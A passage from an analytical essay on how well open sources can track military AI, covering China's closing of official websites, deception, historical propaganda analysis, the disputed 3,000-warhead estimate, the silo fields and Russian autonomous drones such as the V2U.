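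Morris, who also writes the newsletter *PLA Watch*, sees early signs of a "chill" but says analysts are still assessing the effects. His article suggests the chill is incomplete, since in July 2026, seventeen months after the measures came out, he still describes Chinese social media accounts as among the best sources on new weapons and exercises. He is more worried about the PLA's professional literature. The journal *China Military Science* no longer appears to be publicly available, and outsiders lost access to the air force and navy newspapers several years ago. The PLA issued new guidelines on joint operations in November 2020 but has never released the full text.

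In June 2026, two articles reported that Chinese government websites were closing to foreigners. The Epoch Times, a newspaper founded by followers of the Falun Gong spiritual movement and fiercely hostile to the Chinese Communist Party, reported on 11 June that its journalist could not open the Central Party School's website from abroad. At least ten people in various countries had the same trouble, but two in Taiwan got through. Four days later, Li, a contributor to the same newspaper, reported similar restrictions at three ministries. This evidence is weak because only about a dozen people tried to open the school's website and the two articles are not independent of each other.

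Much better evidence comes from *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026). In November 2025, Vincent Brussee, a researcher at Leiden University, tried to open all 13,508 websites on China's official list of government sites. He sent the requests through home internet connections in 14 places, with three 15-second tries per site. He could open 91.3% of the sites from Shanghai, about two-thirds from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and fewer than half from everywhere else.

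Most of the failures were probably not deliberate. When visited from the United States, 8.3% of the sites, or 1,125, explicitly refused access, and Brussee puts the true share at up to 10.5%. Another 39% timed out. These were mostly local sites, far from the country's main internet gateways. Tibet and Xinjiang did not have unusually many of them, though one might expect them to if officials were hiding sensitive regions. Brussee attributes most of the time-outs to congested networks, although he can't rule out that traffic inspection by China's censors adds to them.

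Brussee's results fit the June reports, including the odd exception for Taiwan, since about a third of the sites that refused other foreigners let Taiwanese visitors in. They can't confirm which sites closed in June, because he finished testing seven months earlier. They also don't support Li's statement that over half of government sites are "no longer" accessible, because he had no earlier survey to compare with and many of these sites may have been slow for years. The study gives no figure for the PLA's own websites.

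Brussee thinks fear of open-source intelligence is one motive. An analysis on the website of China's state secrets agency discussed foreign data mining at length in 2018, and in 2022 the State Council told officials to prevent leaks that arise when someone combines many harmless documents. He calls the link circumstantial, and some sites may just want to keep out hackers. The American government also blocks access from mainland China and Hong Kong to various government and military sites.

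Persistent researchers can get round some of these obstacles by using a mainland internet address or buying copied data from sellers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. But open-source intelligence has to stay lawful, and Victor Shih of the University of California San Diego told The China Project that China's revised anti-espionage law could make even public information a national security violation. The risk falls mostly on researchers with family in China and on the people who sell the data.

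### Whether publishing closes the source

In May 2023 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that studies by American think tanks had helped prompt the new restrictions. It named CSET and the Center for a New American Security, whose research touched on the PLA's use of AI. The claim also appears in *The China Project*, on CSET's website and in a 2023 *Time* article by CSET researchers, but these texts add no independent support because they all rely on press coverage and none offers a new witness.

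The studies can't be the whole explanation. China began reviewing large exports of data in September 2022, and the province of Anhui has consistently blocked foreign visitors from its websites since October of that year. The think tanks may have sped up a change already under way, or influenced which databases closed first.

Even if published research made China only modestly more secretive, that would matter for a briefing meant to follow military AI for years. A study that quotes a revealing tender shows the PLA's security officers what to take down. If they remove it, everyone who studies China loses the source, though only the study's researcher gets the credit. Mark Witzke of the Rhodium Group, a research firm, told The China Project that researchers shouldn't hold back, because someone will eventually use any data that is open. That is surely true of intelligence agencies, but an agency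 that reads quietly doesn't give Beijing a reason to close a site, whereas a widely reported study may.

CSET does not cite its PLA requests individually, which protects the source but makes its claims harder for readers to check. An editor can ease this tradeoff by saving a copy of each document before writing about it, but must still decide whether to let outsiders see the copies.

The documents that disappear are also unlikely to be a random sample. If officials remove tenders for targeting software after a study draws attention to them, the next analyst will count fewer and may report that the PLA has lost interest in such software. Counts from before and after the spring of 2023 may differ for reasons unrelated to what the PLA bought.

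CSET's researchers argued in Time that China was harming itself, because analysts without data tend to assume the worst and the loudest voices then win the debate. The researchers had an interest in getting their access back, and described their own work as "accurate, balanced, and responsible". Morris makes a similar argument from experience. In war games, he has watched colleagues playing China guess what they would do in its place and propose nuclear strikes early in a conflict, which he thinks contradicts Chinese doctrine and China's record.

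The argument is plausible but incomplete. Outsiders could already search millions of Chinese articles when the Pentagon repeated the parasite-satellite story and an Air Force intelligence centre changed "should" to "will". Open databases did not prevent those mistakes, but they allowed two outsiders to find them.

### What a state still has to publish

The Chinese government publishes rules so that officials in its tens of thousands of offices will follow them, and tenders so that companies can bid for work. MERICS therefore expects China to keep publishing a great deal, though in a more "curated" form, partly because openness also helps Beijing catch corrupt officials. Brussee, who co-wrote the MERICS report, adds that a government website can't easily demand a phone number or a licence from each visitor, since it has to serve citizens who may have neither.

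Procurement records will probably survive in some form, because secret tenders would not reach the new commercial suppliers that the PLA seems to want. The PLA could, however, move tenders to a site where Chinese companies have to register first. Registering would take suppliers a few minutes, but it would shut out foreign readers completely.

The reply is much weaker for human control of weapons. According to MERICS, Chinese authorities are relatively open about laws and matters that affect citizens' daily lives, but the disclosure rules exempt internal procedures. An order that lets a drone crew skip a confirmation step is an internal procedure. The PLA can tell the crew, their commanders and the engineers who need to know without publishing the order. Public records may therefore continue to show what the PLA buys long after they stop showing how soldiers are allowed to use it.

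### Russia's wartime rules

Russia has made it dangerous to collect or share military information that the government does not publish. In September 2021, five months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Federal Security Service listed unclassified military subjects, such as procurement and morale, and anyone who collected information on them for foreigners could be labelled a "foreign agent". In March 2022 Russia made it a crime to spread "knowingly false" information about its armed forces, with sentences of up to 15 years. Courts have often treated a statement as false because it contradicted the Defence Ministry. Many official websites also began blocking foreign visitors in 2022, apparently after attackers flooded them with traffic.

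A Russian engineer who saw a drone pick the wrong target would therefore have good reason to keep quiet, so the absence of such stories from the Russian press is very weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Russia can't hide equipment that crashes in Ukraine, though. Ukrainian technicians take the wreckage apart, and their government often has an interest in showing what they find. If they examined hundreds of drones of one type and never reported software for choosing targets, that would be some evidence that the type has none, unless they were keeping a discovery to themselves.

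### Deception

Sometimes an armed force hides the truth by publishing something. It can stage a display under conditions that suit the equipment, or exaggerate what it has to frighten an opponent. It can also describe a project truthfully but leave out the important part, or plant a text where foreigners will read it. A 2013 PLA textbook on space operations recommends deception, feints and concealment as ways of "creating errors in the enemy's judgment", as Arran Hope reports in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief* (2025).

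The Shijian experimental satellites, Hope's subject, are a good example of omission. When China launched Shijian-21 in October 2021, Xinhua described it as mainly a test of ways to reduce space debris. In January 2022 the satellite docked with a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it to a higher orbit, where it posed no danger to others. Xinhua's description was true, but it didn't mention that such a spacecraft could perhaps also drag away someone else's satellite. Even a careful reading of the Chinese text would not have revealed this, but people who tracked the satellite could see what it did.

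Tracking still can't show what China intends to do with the technique. Hope takes the lack of published data as a sign of possible military use. That is reasonable, because Chinese authorities publish more about their other satellite programmes, but it is weak evidence, since engineers may also keep quiet about experiments that could fail. The case shows concealment but doesn't prove that China set out to deceive anyone.

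The Iranian missile photograph of July 2008 is a clearer case of deception. Sepah News, the media arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, published a picture of four missiles rising from the desert. The news agency AFP distributed it, and large newspapers in several countries printed it on their front pages. Then a nearly identical photograph appeared, with three missiles in the air and a fourth still on its launcher. Someone had apparently covered up a failed launch by copying parts of the picture, including the smoke. AFP withdrew the image.

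The false picture would have passed several standard checks. The Guards' own outlet published it, so a check of the source's authority would have found no problem. Many newspapers printed it, which would have looked like confirmation, but they all used the same file. It contained little text that could be mistranslated. A close look at the repeated smoke exposed the fake, and so did the second photograph. Today's image generators could draw four different clouds, so a close look might no longer work. An independent photograph or a missile-warning satellite's record of the launches would still expose the fake.

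Other kinds of deception need different checks.

| Kind of deception | What might expose it | What would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Staged display | Uncut footage, a trial with jamming or bad weather, sightings with ordinary units | Confirming that the event took place |
| Exaggeration to deter | Independent images, budgets, maintenance contracts | Checking the source's rank, counting reports |
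| Concealment by omission | Tracking, satellite pictures, wreckage, supplier records | Retranslating the announcement |
| Text planted for foreign readers | Textbooks and orders written for the force's own members | Confirming the author and quoting accurately |

Text planted for foreign readers may be the hardest to detect, because everything in it except the intention can be authentic. In 2024, Lieutenant General He Lei publicly called for people to keep authority over life-and-death decisions. This might be his sincere view, the PLA's policy or reassurance for foreign audiences, and quoting him accurately doesn't show which. It would help to know whether the PLA teaches its drone crews the same principle, and whether it asks suppliers to give operators a way to stop an attack.

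An analyst can also be too suspicious. If they assume that every alarming Chinese text is a bluff and every reassuring one a trick, no text can change their mind. Claims of deception need evidence as much as claims about drones do, and it helps to consider how difficult or damaging the deception would be. A general can easily give a falsely reassuring interview, and the PLA can easily publish a single false tender. But it could hardly fake thousands of tenders without also misleading the Chinese companies it wants to bid for them.

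## How often such inferences have been right

Studying foreign media for military secrets sometimes works well, though analysts can misjudge a source, mistranslate it, read too much into it or fall for a deception. A former analyst later checked how well it had worked for one country in one war.

During the Second World War, a unit of the US Federal Communications Commission studied German broadcasts and newspapers to work out what the Nazi leaders expected and planned. The unit later became the Foreign Broadcast Information Service. In *Propaganda Analysis* (1959), Alexander George, one of its wartime analysts, compared its inferences with captured German documents, above all the diaries of the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels. According to the CIA's *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), a memo on the history of the method, he found that 81% of the inferences were accurate.

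### What the 81% covers

The analysts assumed that the Nazi leaders used the media for a purpose. When German broadcasts changed, the analysts asked what the propagandists hoped to achieve, and then what plan, expectation or event would make them want it. Harold Graves, who had organised the unit, explained the idea to Congress in 1944 with the example of a boy who has been in a fight. If he is asked who won and replies that the other boy didn't fight fair, he has obviously lost. In the same way, a burst of German stories about enemy atrocities might mean that a battle was going badly.

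To score an inference, George needed a German record that could confirm or contradict it, and *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (George, 1956) describes some of these records. One question was whether Germany would launch another great offensive in Russia in the summer of 1943. In late May, an American general returned from Washington with the view that the Germans would soon attack on a "monstrous" scale. But in his order of 13 March, Hitler had spoken only of taking the initiative in certain sectors, and on 7 May Goebbels wrote in his diary of a "limited offensive" towards Kursk.

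The attack on Kursk began on 5 July. George reasonably treats it as limited because it fell well short of the German offensives of the previous two summers. But it involved well over half a million German soldiers, so a stricter judge could have called it a major offensive and marked a prediction of "no major offensive" wrong.

The CIA's review of the book, *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, makes clear that George's percentage covers only the inferences that the records could settle. This matters because the share of all inferences that were right could be quite different. As an invented example, suppose analysts made 100 inferences and the records could settle 60 of them. A score of 81% would mean that about 49 of those 60 were right. The share of all 100 that were right could then be anywhere from about 49%, if the other 40 were all wrong, to about 89%, if they were all right.

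The 81% score also lacks a benchmark. Most weeks of a war bring no new offensive, so an analyst who always predicted none would usually be right without listening to any broadcasts. How impressive the score is depends on how hard the questions were. George was also grading the work of his own former unit, and he already knew what had happened when he matched an inference with a diary entry.

George seems to have been candid about doubtful cases. German broadcasts to Brazil changed before U-boats torpedoed five Brazilian ships on 15 August 1942. He had evidence that Hitler had authorised a submarine attack in Brazilian waters, but he acknowledges that he had no direct proof that the broadcasts were linked to the plan.

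### Promises of retaliation

British analysts, not the FCC, made the most famous inference in the book. In 1943 the Allies knew about strange installations in northern France, which the British Air Ministry thought were launching sites for a new weapon. But the missiles took so long to arrive that some senior officers suspected a hoax to draw bombers away from more important targets.

The British propaganda analysts had separate evidence from Goebbels's promises of retaliation to the German public. They assumed that he would not deliberately mislead his own people about a new source of German strength, and concluded that Germany probably did have a new weapon. They also assumed that he wouldn't start making the promise more than about three months before he could keep it, which let them estimate when the German leaders expected the weapon to be ready.

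Such an estimate could match Hitler's expectations and still be wrong about when the bombs would fall. On 10 September 1943 Goebbels wrote in his diary that, according to Hitler, British air raids had delayed the preparations by four to eight weeks. George counts this entry as partial confirmation of the analysis, although the first flying bombs did not hit London until June 1944.

The American analysts didn't do as well with the same propaganda. They also did worse than the British in 1942, before the Allied landings in North Africa. Both were listening to the same enemy, but the British had better instructions. Nobody had briefed the Americans to look for German concern about North Africa, so they kept looking for signs that Germany expected a landing across the English Channel or in northern Europe.

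The method later had at least one striking success with China. On 1 November 1950, about two weeks after Chinese troops had entered North Korea, other American intelligence organisations were reporting 18,000 Chinese "volunteers" there. Analysts at the Foreign Broadcast Information Service put the number at 100,000 or more, purely because the propaganda campaign in China was so unusual. *Propanal* (Terrazas, 2021), a US Army officer's thesis, calls the estimate fairly accurate. It also cites internal assessments that propaganda analysis would have predicted Yugoslavia's break with the Soviet bloc. Those assessments are much weaker evidence, since warning signs are easy to find after the event. Another CIA office thought analysts should draw conclusions only about the propaganda itself and called going further "dangerous".

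### Whether the same conditions hold for military AI

Long and nearly complete files helped these analysts greatly. In 1971 China issued its 496th "serious warning" about American aircraft in its airspace. According to the CIA memo, China had not acted on the previous 495, so an analyst could safely expect no retaliation. In December 1978 the files showed that China was threatening Vietnam in terms it had not used since it invaded India in 1962, and China attacked two months later. Analysts could draw both inferences by comparing new statements with a long record of earlier ones, without a brilliant reading of any single text. A briefing that prints a handful of items each month, picked partly because they look new, doesn't give its readers such a record.

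The analysts also needed media that the leaders controlled and used for a purpose. The memo's author already worried in 1988 that Soviet media were becoming too varied for the old assumptions to hold. The party controls Chinese military newspapers, but *PLA Daily* prints authors who disagree about human supervision of AI, so a new argument in the paper needn't reflect a change of policy. Tenders and company brochures are even further from what George studied, because their authors want bids or customers and aren't trying to manage public opinion.

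Military AI probably differs most from the wartime cases in what leaders have to tell their own people. Goebbels had to keep up the spirits of Germans whose cities were being bombed. George's examples of actions a government might want to prepare its public for include declaring a war that would shock its own people and using an unconventional weapon that would offend their morals. Few civilians would ever hear that a confirmation step had been removed from a drone's software, so a government would not need to spend months preparing them for it.

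Propaganda analysis might still show that leaders expected a war in which they would use such drones, but it would be much less likely to show that they had changed the software. George's 81% doesn't measure the accuracy of inferences of that kind. It also isn't an average for all wartime propaganda analysis. In 1988 the memo's author knew of no comparable published study of the unit's wartime work on other countries' media.

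### Three thousand warheads

A later project had far more text to work with than most briefings, but reached a conclusion that was almost certainly wrong. After the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, Chinese news reports described thousands of radiation technicians rushing to the area. Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official who taught at Georgetown University, asked his students to find out why. The Fiscal Times' *Georgetown Students Expose China's Nuclear Weapons Secrets* (2011) describes how about two dozen of them spent three years studying the tunnels where China's missile force hides its weapons.

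Few of the students knew Chinese. They scanned books and documents, converted the images to text, ran it through translation software, and gave the promising passages to the Chinese speakers. This gave them a searchable collection of more than 1.4 million words. They also used satellite images, blogs, a 400-page manual normally available only to Chinese military personnel, and two television dramas about missile troops. The dramas' depictions of how units operated matched the manual.

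The students were right that the tunnels were important. In December 2009 Chinese state television reported that the missile force had built more than 3,000 miles of them. Some Pentagon officials said the students' project was part of the reason the Pentagon's 2011 report on China's military highlighted new tunnels for the first time.

Karber then suggested, based on the tunnels, that China could have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, when most experts put the number between 80 and 400. In a radio interview, WHQR's *Team Ignites Debate Over China's Nuclear Tunnels* (2011), he insisted that he didn't know the number and was only raising a question. He pointed out that Chinese writers recommended about a mile between missiles in a tunnel, which might mean a larger force if there were 3,000 miles of tunnel.

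Karber's method of estimating China's arsenal from its tunnels works only if China fills them. A country might instead dig far more tunnel than its missiles need, so that an enemy wouldn't know where to aim. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) advised Karber to look at America's nuclear history. In 1979 the United States planned to move 200 missiles around among 4,600 shelters, and a Soviet analyst who assumed one missile per shelter would have overestimated the number of missiles by a factor of 23. Zhang, in *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"*, likewise argues that the tunnels protect a small force from a first strike.

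Karber also cited apparent Chinese sources for a large arsenal, which he listed on a slide shown on 26 September 2011 under the heading of Chinese statements on nuclear weapons. Gregory Kulacki, who had helped to trace the parasite-satellite story, looked them up. He reported in *Research in the Internet Age* (2011) that they were blog posts by people asking whether a rumour that China had 2,350 warheads was true. The bloggers gave the rumour's source as *The Trend*, a Hong Kong magazine.

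Kulacki travelled to Hong Kong and found the article, which was from September 1995. *The Sources of Karber's Sources* (Kulacki, 2011) compares it with one that Bradley Hahn, an American naval officer, published in the British journal *Navy International* in 1986. Both articles gave a breakdown of China's arsenal.

| Kind of warhead | Hahn, 1986 | *The Trend*, 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs | 44% | 40% |
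| Strategic missiles | 34% | 34% |
| Tactical missiles | 20% | 25% |
| Mines | 2% | 1% |

The sister magazine of *The Trend* had covered the subject two weeks earlier. It put the arsenal at 1,245 warheads in 1985, close to Hahn's 1,230 for 1986, and gave no later figure, even though the article appeared in 1995. Kulacki says only that the Hong Kong writers appear to have borrowed from Hahn. The writers and Hahn could have shared a source, but the writers more likely used an American estimate that was nine years out of date than secret Chinese information.

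Usenet, an early internet discussion system, came after the magazine and before the blogs. In a thread preserved as *China's Nuclear Arsenal (long)* (Zheng 1996), a participant recalled that *The Trend* had quoted an internal document of the Chinese Defence Ministry. The critics disagree about this document. Kulacki writes that the magazine's authors claimed to have used one. The nuclear-weapons researcher Jeffrey Lewis writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011) that the article cites no leaked document and that the Usenet participant was mistaken. None of the three had seen the document, and neither had Karber.

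Karber defended the slide by arguing that many Chinese sources repeated the figure. Kulacki replied that thousands of websites also repeat the story of aliens at Roswell. The mistake was avoidable, since one of the blog posts on the slide quoted Hahn by name. Karber later changed the slide, but according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue*, the new version labelled the 2,350 figure "PRC '95 data" and cited another blog post that credited *The Trend*.

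The strongest objection to the claim that China has 3,000 nuclear warheads is based on its plutonium supply, and it holds regardless of who copied the figure from whom. A warhead needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and outsiders can estimate how much of each a country has made. In *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, written for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Kristensen (2011) calculates that an arsenal of that size would need 9 to 12 tons of plutonium, while China had about 1.8 tons left for weapons. That would be enough for 450 to 600 warheads if China used all of it. Kristensen estimated that it actually had about 240.

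Karber answered that China might have kept making fissile material after 1991, when outsiders thought it had stopped, or taken plutonium from civilian reactors. He was right that nobody outside China could rule this out. But China would have needed five to seven times as much plutonium as the estimates allowed, and his only evidence for that was the tunnels and the rumour. In 2020 the Pentagon, which had access to secret evidence, still put the arsenal in the low 200s of warheads.

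Estimates based on secret evidence have not always been more accurate. Kristensen notes that in 1984 the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that China had 360 warheads and projected that it would have 818 by 1994. Declassified American estimates from the mid-1990s put the arsenal at only 200 to 300.

### The silo fields

In his radio interview, Karber contrasted China's tunnels with ordinary missile silos, which go straight down and leave a hole visible from above. Ten years later, China was also digging ordinary silos.

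In June 2021 Lewis and his colleague Decker Eveleth, at the Middlebury Institute in California, reported finding about 120 silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province. Eveleth had searched commercial satellite pictures for dome-shaped covers like those over silos at a known Chinese missile training area. In July Kristensen and Matt Korda at FAS described a second field near Hami, in Xinjiang, and in August a researcher at a US Air Force institute found a third in Inner Mongolia. The three fields had between 250 and 300 silos altogether, whereas China had previously had about 20 for its long-range missiles.

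Some Chinese commentators suggested that the Yumen site was a wind farm. Anyone with the pictures could test this, because wind turbines don't need a cover over each hole during construction, and finished ones have towers and blades. The Pentagon described all three fields in its annual report that November, and later said that China had put missiles in at least some of the silos.

The researchers' claim was easy to check because they gave the location and number of the silos. A sceptic could buy a picture of the same desert from another company or ask for an older one to see when the digging began. Silos also stay in place for decades, so there was no hurry to check. Karber's students had also used satellite images but sometimes misinterpreted them. They identified a valley near Kunming as a base for a large mobile missile, apparently because of a post on a Chinese military forum. Kristensen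 placed a picture of the launcher on the satellite image and found that the roads and tunnel entrances were too narrow for it.

Hardly any of the work on the silos required a translator. FAS researchers wrote in December 2025 that advanced Chinese language skills are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for studying China's nuclear forces from open sources, although they also called those skills irreplaceable.

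The pictures couldn't show how many missiles China would put in the silos, or how many warheads on each missile. China might have filled every silo or moved a few missiles among them, as it might have done with the tunnels. Cordesman's *China and the New Strategic Nuclear Arms Race* finds the same gap across open-source research on China, which covers missiles and other delivery systems much better than the stock of warheads. By 2024 the Pentagon thought China had more than 600 warheads, many more than in 2020 but only about a fifth of what Karber had suggested for 2011.

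An AI model that picks targets is harder to find than a warhead. It requires no excavation or plutonium production, and an army can copy it to a thousand drones without changing how they look.

### Russian military AI before and after the invasion

CNA's work on Russia is closer to a test of inferences about AI itself. In May 2021 CNA published the final report of a year-long project that had also produced more than 20 newsletters for the Pentagon's AI centre. Its analysts concluded from official statements and military writing that Russian policymakers and security experts considered AI essential to the future success of their armed forces. The Russian military was concentrating on autonomy and on managing information for commanders. Many Russians wanted an operator to stay involved in decisions, but some thought total autonomy was inevitable.

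The analysts also described a shortage of experts and heavy dependence on state money. They warned that many people who speak and write about AI don't necessarily understand it, and that their military section relied more on Russian news reports than other sections did. An appendix of about 25 pages covers Russian military systems related to AI and autonomy.

Russia invaded Ukraine nine months after the 2021 report. In September 2022, analysts who had worked on the report wrote in a short paper for CNA that open-source research "has not identified" any use of AI in Russian operations in Ukraine. Readers of the 2021 report might well have expected the war to reveal some of this technology, but the analysts added that its use was hard to judge because AI lacks the usual visual signs.

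They could also see that Russian units were using reconnaissance drones to find targets for artillery, with some success, and were losing many of them. Soldiers relied heavily on small commercial Chinese drones, which volunteers helped to supply. Russia had too few long-range combat drones and seemed to be turning to Iran for more. It used a few robots to clear mines, but almost no ground combat robots.

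The 2021 report's account of what Russian leaders wanted was supported by later events. In August 2022 the Defence Ministry announced a new department for AI in weapons, so they were still interested after six months of war. The shortages CNA had described also fit what happened. But anyone who took the 25-page appendix as a list of equipment ready for a large war would have been badly misled, because many systems that appear in Russian news reports are prototypes.

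The 2022 finding needs the same care because the analysts in effect reported two absences, one of which is much better evidence than the other. If the Russian army had used combat robots widely, someone would probably have filmed them, so nearly seven months without footage is good evidence that it hadn't. Software that sorts reports in a headquarters could have been running the whole time without outsiders noticing, so the lack of sightings is very weak evidence that it wasn't. Later evidence that Russian drones were becoming more autonomous doesn't settle what the headquarters were using in 2022.

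CNA deserves credit for looking back, since few publishers of briefings remind readers what they wrote the year before. But the paper doesn't provide a score like George's. It describes itself as reflections and says it was not intended as a sourced document. It doesn't list the expectations of 2021 and mark each one right or wrong, which would have been difficult because the main findings rarely state what Russia would do by what date. Events in any particular year could not disprove, for example, a consensus that AI is essential to future success.

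Without a score of that kind, a claim that a briefing on military AI is reliable rests mostly on its writers' reputation. Even a subscriber who had read every issue could not tell whether the editor was right nine times out of ten or five. Famous cases are a poor substitute for a score, because people remember the silos and the 3,000 warheads and forget the hundreds of ordinary inferences that nobody checked.

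## Which safety-relevant changes would leave a public trace

A briefing can warn its readers about a change in military AI only if four things are true:

1. The change leaves a trace in public.
2. Someone collects the trace.
3. The analyst recognises what it means.
4. The reader learns of it in time.

Each premise matters only if the ones before it hold, so the chances multiply. If each had an 80% chance of holding, readers would hear about 41% of changes in time. At 60% each, they would hear about only 13%. These invented percentages illustrate how editors could do a decent job at every step and still miss most of what their readers need to know.

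Changes differ a great deal in how visible they are.

| Change | Likeliest public trace | Likeliest false alarm | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People stop approving each strike | Wreckage without a radio link, crews' accounts, footage | A drone that only follows a target a person chose, or flies to fixed coordinates | Software settings, orders to crews |
| AI enters nuclear command | Official statements, research on early warning | A paper or speech about the idea | Almost everything, above all how software filters warnings |
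| Commanders rely more on decision-support systems | Tenders, exercise reports, complaints about officers who trust software too much | A purchase or a demonstration | How often commanders overrule the software |
| Testing standards rise or fall | Published standards, tenders for test sites, technical articles | A new standard that nobody follows | Test results, permission to skip tests |
| Units adopt general-purpose models | Tenders that name a model | An office assistant reported as a weapon | Free downloads, what the model is connected to |
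| AI enters offensive cyber operations | Tenders for practice networks, reports from victims | A tool for training defenders | Targets, attacks that nobody noticed |
| Accidents | Witnesses, video, wreckage | A mechanical fault or human error blamed on AI | Causes, near misses |

### Traces and false alarms

A drone that needs a person's approval for each strike also needs a link to that person, usually a radio or a cable. Wreckage is therefore a good place to look for a loss of human control, but an analyst has to know which kind of control has gone. For example, according to CSIS, the operator of a Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood, locks on to a target, and software then tracks the target by its contrast and movement. If jamming cuts the link, the drone continues the attack.

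A person has approved the strike, so it would be wrong to report that the drone picks its own targets. But once the link is gone, nobody can call off the attack if a bus drives into view. All the mass-produced versions have this software, and Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025 alone. An analyst waiting for a fully autonomous weapon could easily overlook a smaller loss of control that affects thousands of strikes.

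Company publicity causes another kind of false alarm. From 2021 the Russian drone maker Kronshtadt promoted swarms in which software would divide up the work, and it designed an aircraft, the Grom, to manage up to ten smaller drones. CSIS found no sign that anyone had fielded these swarms, and its Ukrainian military contacts could not confirm any use of them. Russia readily tries out unfinished equipment in combat, so it would probably have tried swarms if it had them. The Grom was still in development in 2024, and in 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy. A 2021 briefing could have translated the company's claims accurately and still warned readers about a capability that Russia does not appear to have fielded.

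In nuclear command, software is probably more likely to filter warning data than to launch missiles. An early-warning centre might use it to sort radar and satellite data, so that the leader who decides whether to launch sees only what the software has passed on. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state could keep that agreement and still automate every step before the decision.

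The CRINK Alliance Project's *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025) makes a claim about nuclear command that readers can't check. ("CRINK" stands for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.) The report was written for the US Army from open sources. One sentence on Russian propaganda ends by stating that AI tools are "being explored for nuclear C2", or command and control. Judging by their titles, the sentence's three references are all about disinformation. They may well support the part on propaganda, and the claim about nuclear command could be true too, but none of them appears to address it.

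Decision-support systems leave many public traces, such as tenders and exercise reports. These may show that an army wants or uses the software, but they mostly don't show how much commanders rely on it, that is, how often they accept its suggestions without checking them. Two headquarters running the same program could look identical from outside even if officers overrule it daily in one and never in the other.

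Analysts also can't easily guess the answer from what they know of an army's habits. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul think decision-support systems appeal to the PLA because it distrusts its officers' judgement. But Bresnick suggests in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralised decision-making may keep it from using them well. Both claims could be true if generals buy the software but don't let junior officers act on it.

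The speed of attacks is an indirect clue to whether people still check targets. Russian software called Glaz/Groza turns drone footage into targeting data, and CSIS reports that it cut the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes. A person can still check a target in a few minutes, but if the time fell to a few seconds, a careful check would hardly be possible, even if the manual required one.

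Testing standards leave a better paper trail than most changes because manufacturers have to read them. Russia's Defence Ministry has spent about two decades standardising its automated command systems, and CSIS was able to list the categories of standards from an article in the journal *Voyennaya Mysl*. But front-line units still depend on commercial tools and software written by volunteers, so someone who read only the standards would learn what the ministry wanted but little about what soldiers were using.

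Procurement records are most useful for tracking general-purpose models, because buyers often name the model they want. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe several PLA requests for DeepSeek's models. In August 2025, one unit wanted a model to translate, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another buyer, in an undated request, wanted DeepSeek in a system for commanding a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles. Both requests could fairly be reported as the PLA adopting DeepSeek, but an error in an order to a group of unmanned vehicles would be much more dangerous than one in a translated memo.

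McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is deploying" such models, but their evidence consists of requests, and they acknowledge that it doesn't support comprehensive claims about adoption. The records can also understate adoption, because a unit with its own computers could install a free model without publishing anything.

The same collection includes one of the few public signs of AI in offensive cyber operations. In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui province requested a cyber range (a practice network) that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and be capable of "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Those phrases could describe training for hackers or an automated opponent for people learning to defend a network. McFaul and Bresnick conclude only that the PLA is exploring the use of these models. If the PLA did use one in a real attack, the victim would be more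 likely to find out than someone reading tenders, but victims often don't disclose attacks.

Accidents are harder to hide than software settings because they can leave wreckage and witnesses, but their causes are easy to hide. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert interviewed by the Ukrainian news agency UNN warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could malfunction and threaten friendly troops or civilians. If one hit its own side's truck, outsiders might not be able to tell whether the software misread the image, someone programmed the wrong area, or a damaged wing sent it off course. Outsiders could learn a lot about how safe the weapons are from near misses, but these leave no wreckage.

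### An update that nobody can see

Suppose an army has 5,000 drones of one type. When the software detects a vehicle, it draws a box around it on the operator's screen, and the drone attacks only if the operator presses a button. The army then sends out a software update that lets the drones attack without the button press. The box still appears on the screen, and no document or visible part of the drones changes.

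None of the usual sources would help an analyst detect the update. The army doesn't need a new tender, because its maintenance contract already covers updates. The manual still requires a person to "supervise" the drone, and the operator does watch a screen. Wreckage contains the same camera, computer and radio as before. An analyst would be just as likely to see this evidence without the update, so it shouldn't change their estimate of whether the update happened.

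The update might be revealed in a few ways. Engineers could compare the software from two captured drones, if the memory survived the crash and they could read it. An intelligence service might notice that operators no longer sent a command before each attack, though it would probably not publish this. Crews would also have to learn about the change, and one of the hundreds of people involved might mention it online. The difficulty of keeping a rule secret for years when every drone crew knows it is a fair objection to the thought experiment. This objection applies more to a country at war, where soldiers film the fighting and the enemy collects the wreckage, than to the PLA in peacetime.

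Safety improvements would be just as hard to see. If the army restored the button a year later, the drones would still look the same, so a government that promised to keep people in control would have trouble proving that it had.

### The drone without a modem

The V2U is a small Russian attack drone with a range of about 40 to 60 kilometres and a warhead of up to 3 kilograms. Based on this drone, CSIS judges that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". In this case, removing human control did involve removing a part. Drones that the Ukrainians intercepted in June and July 2025 contained LTE modems, which connect to mobile phone networks and could have let an operator intervene. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem and no other way to communicate externally.

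Had the Russians left the modems in and stopped using them, the wreckage would have looked much as it did in the summer.

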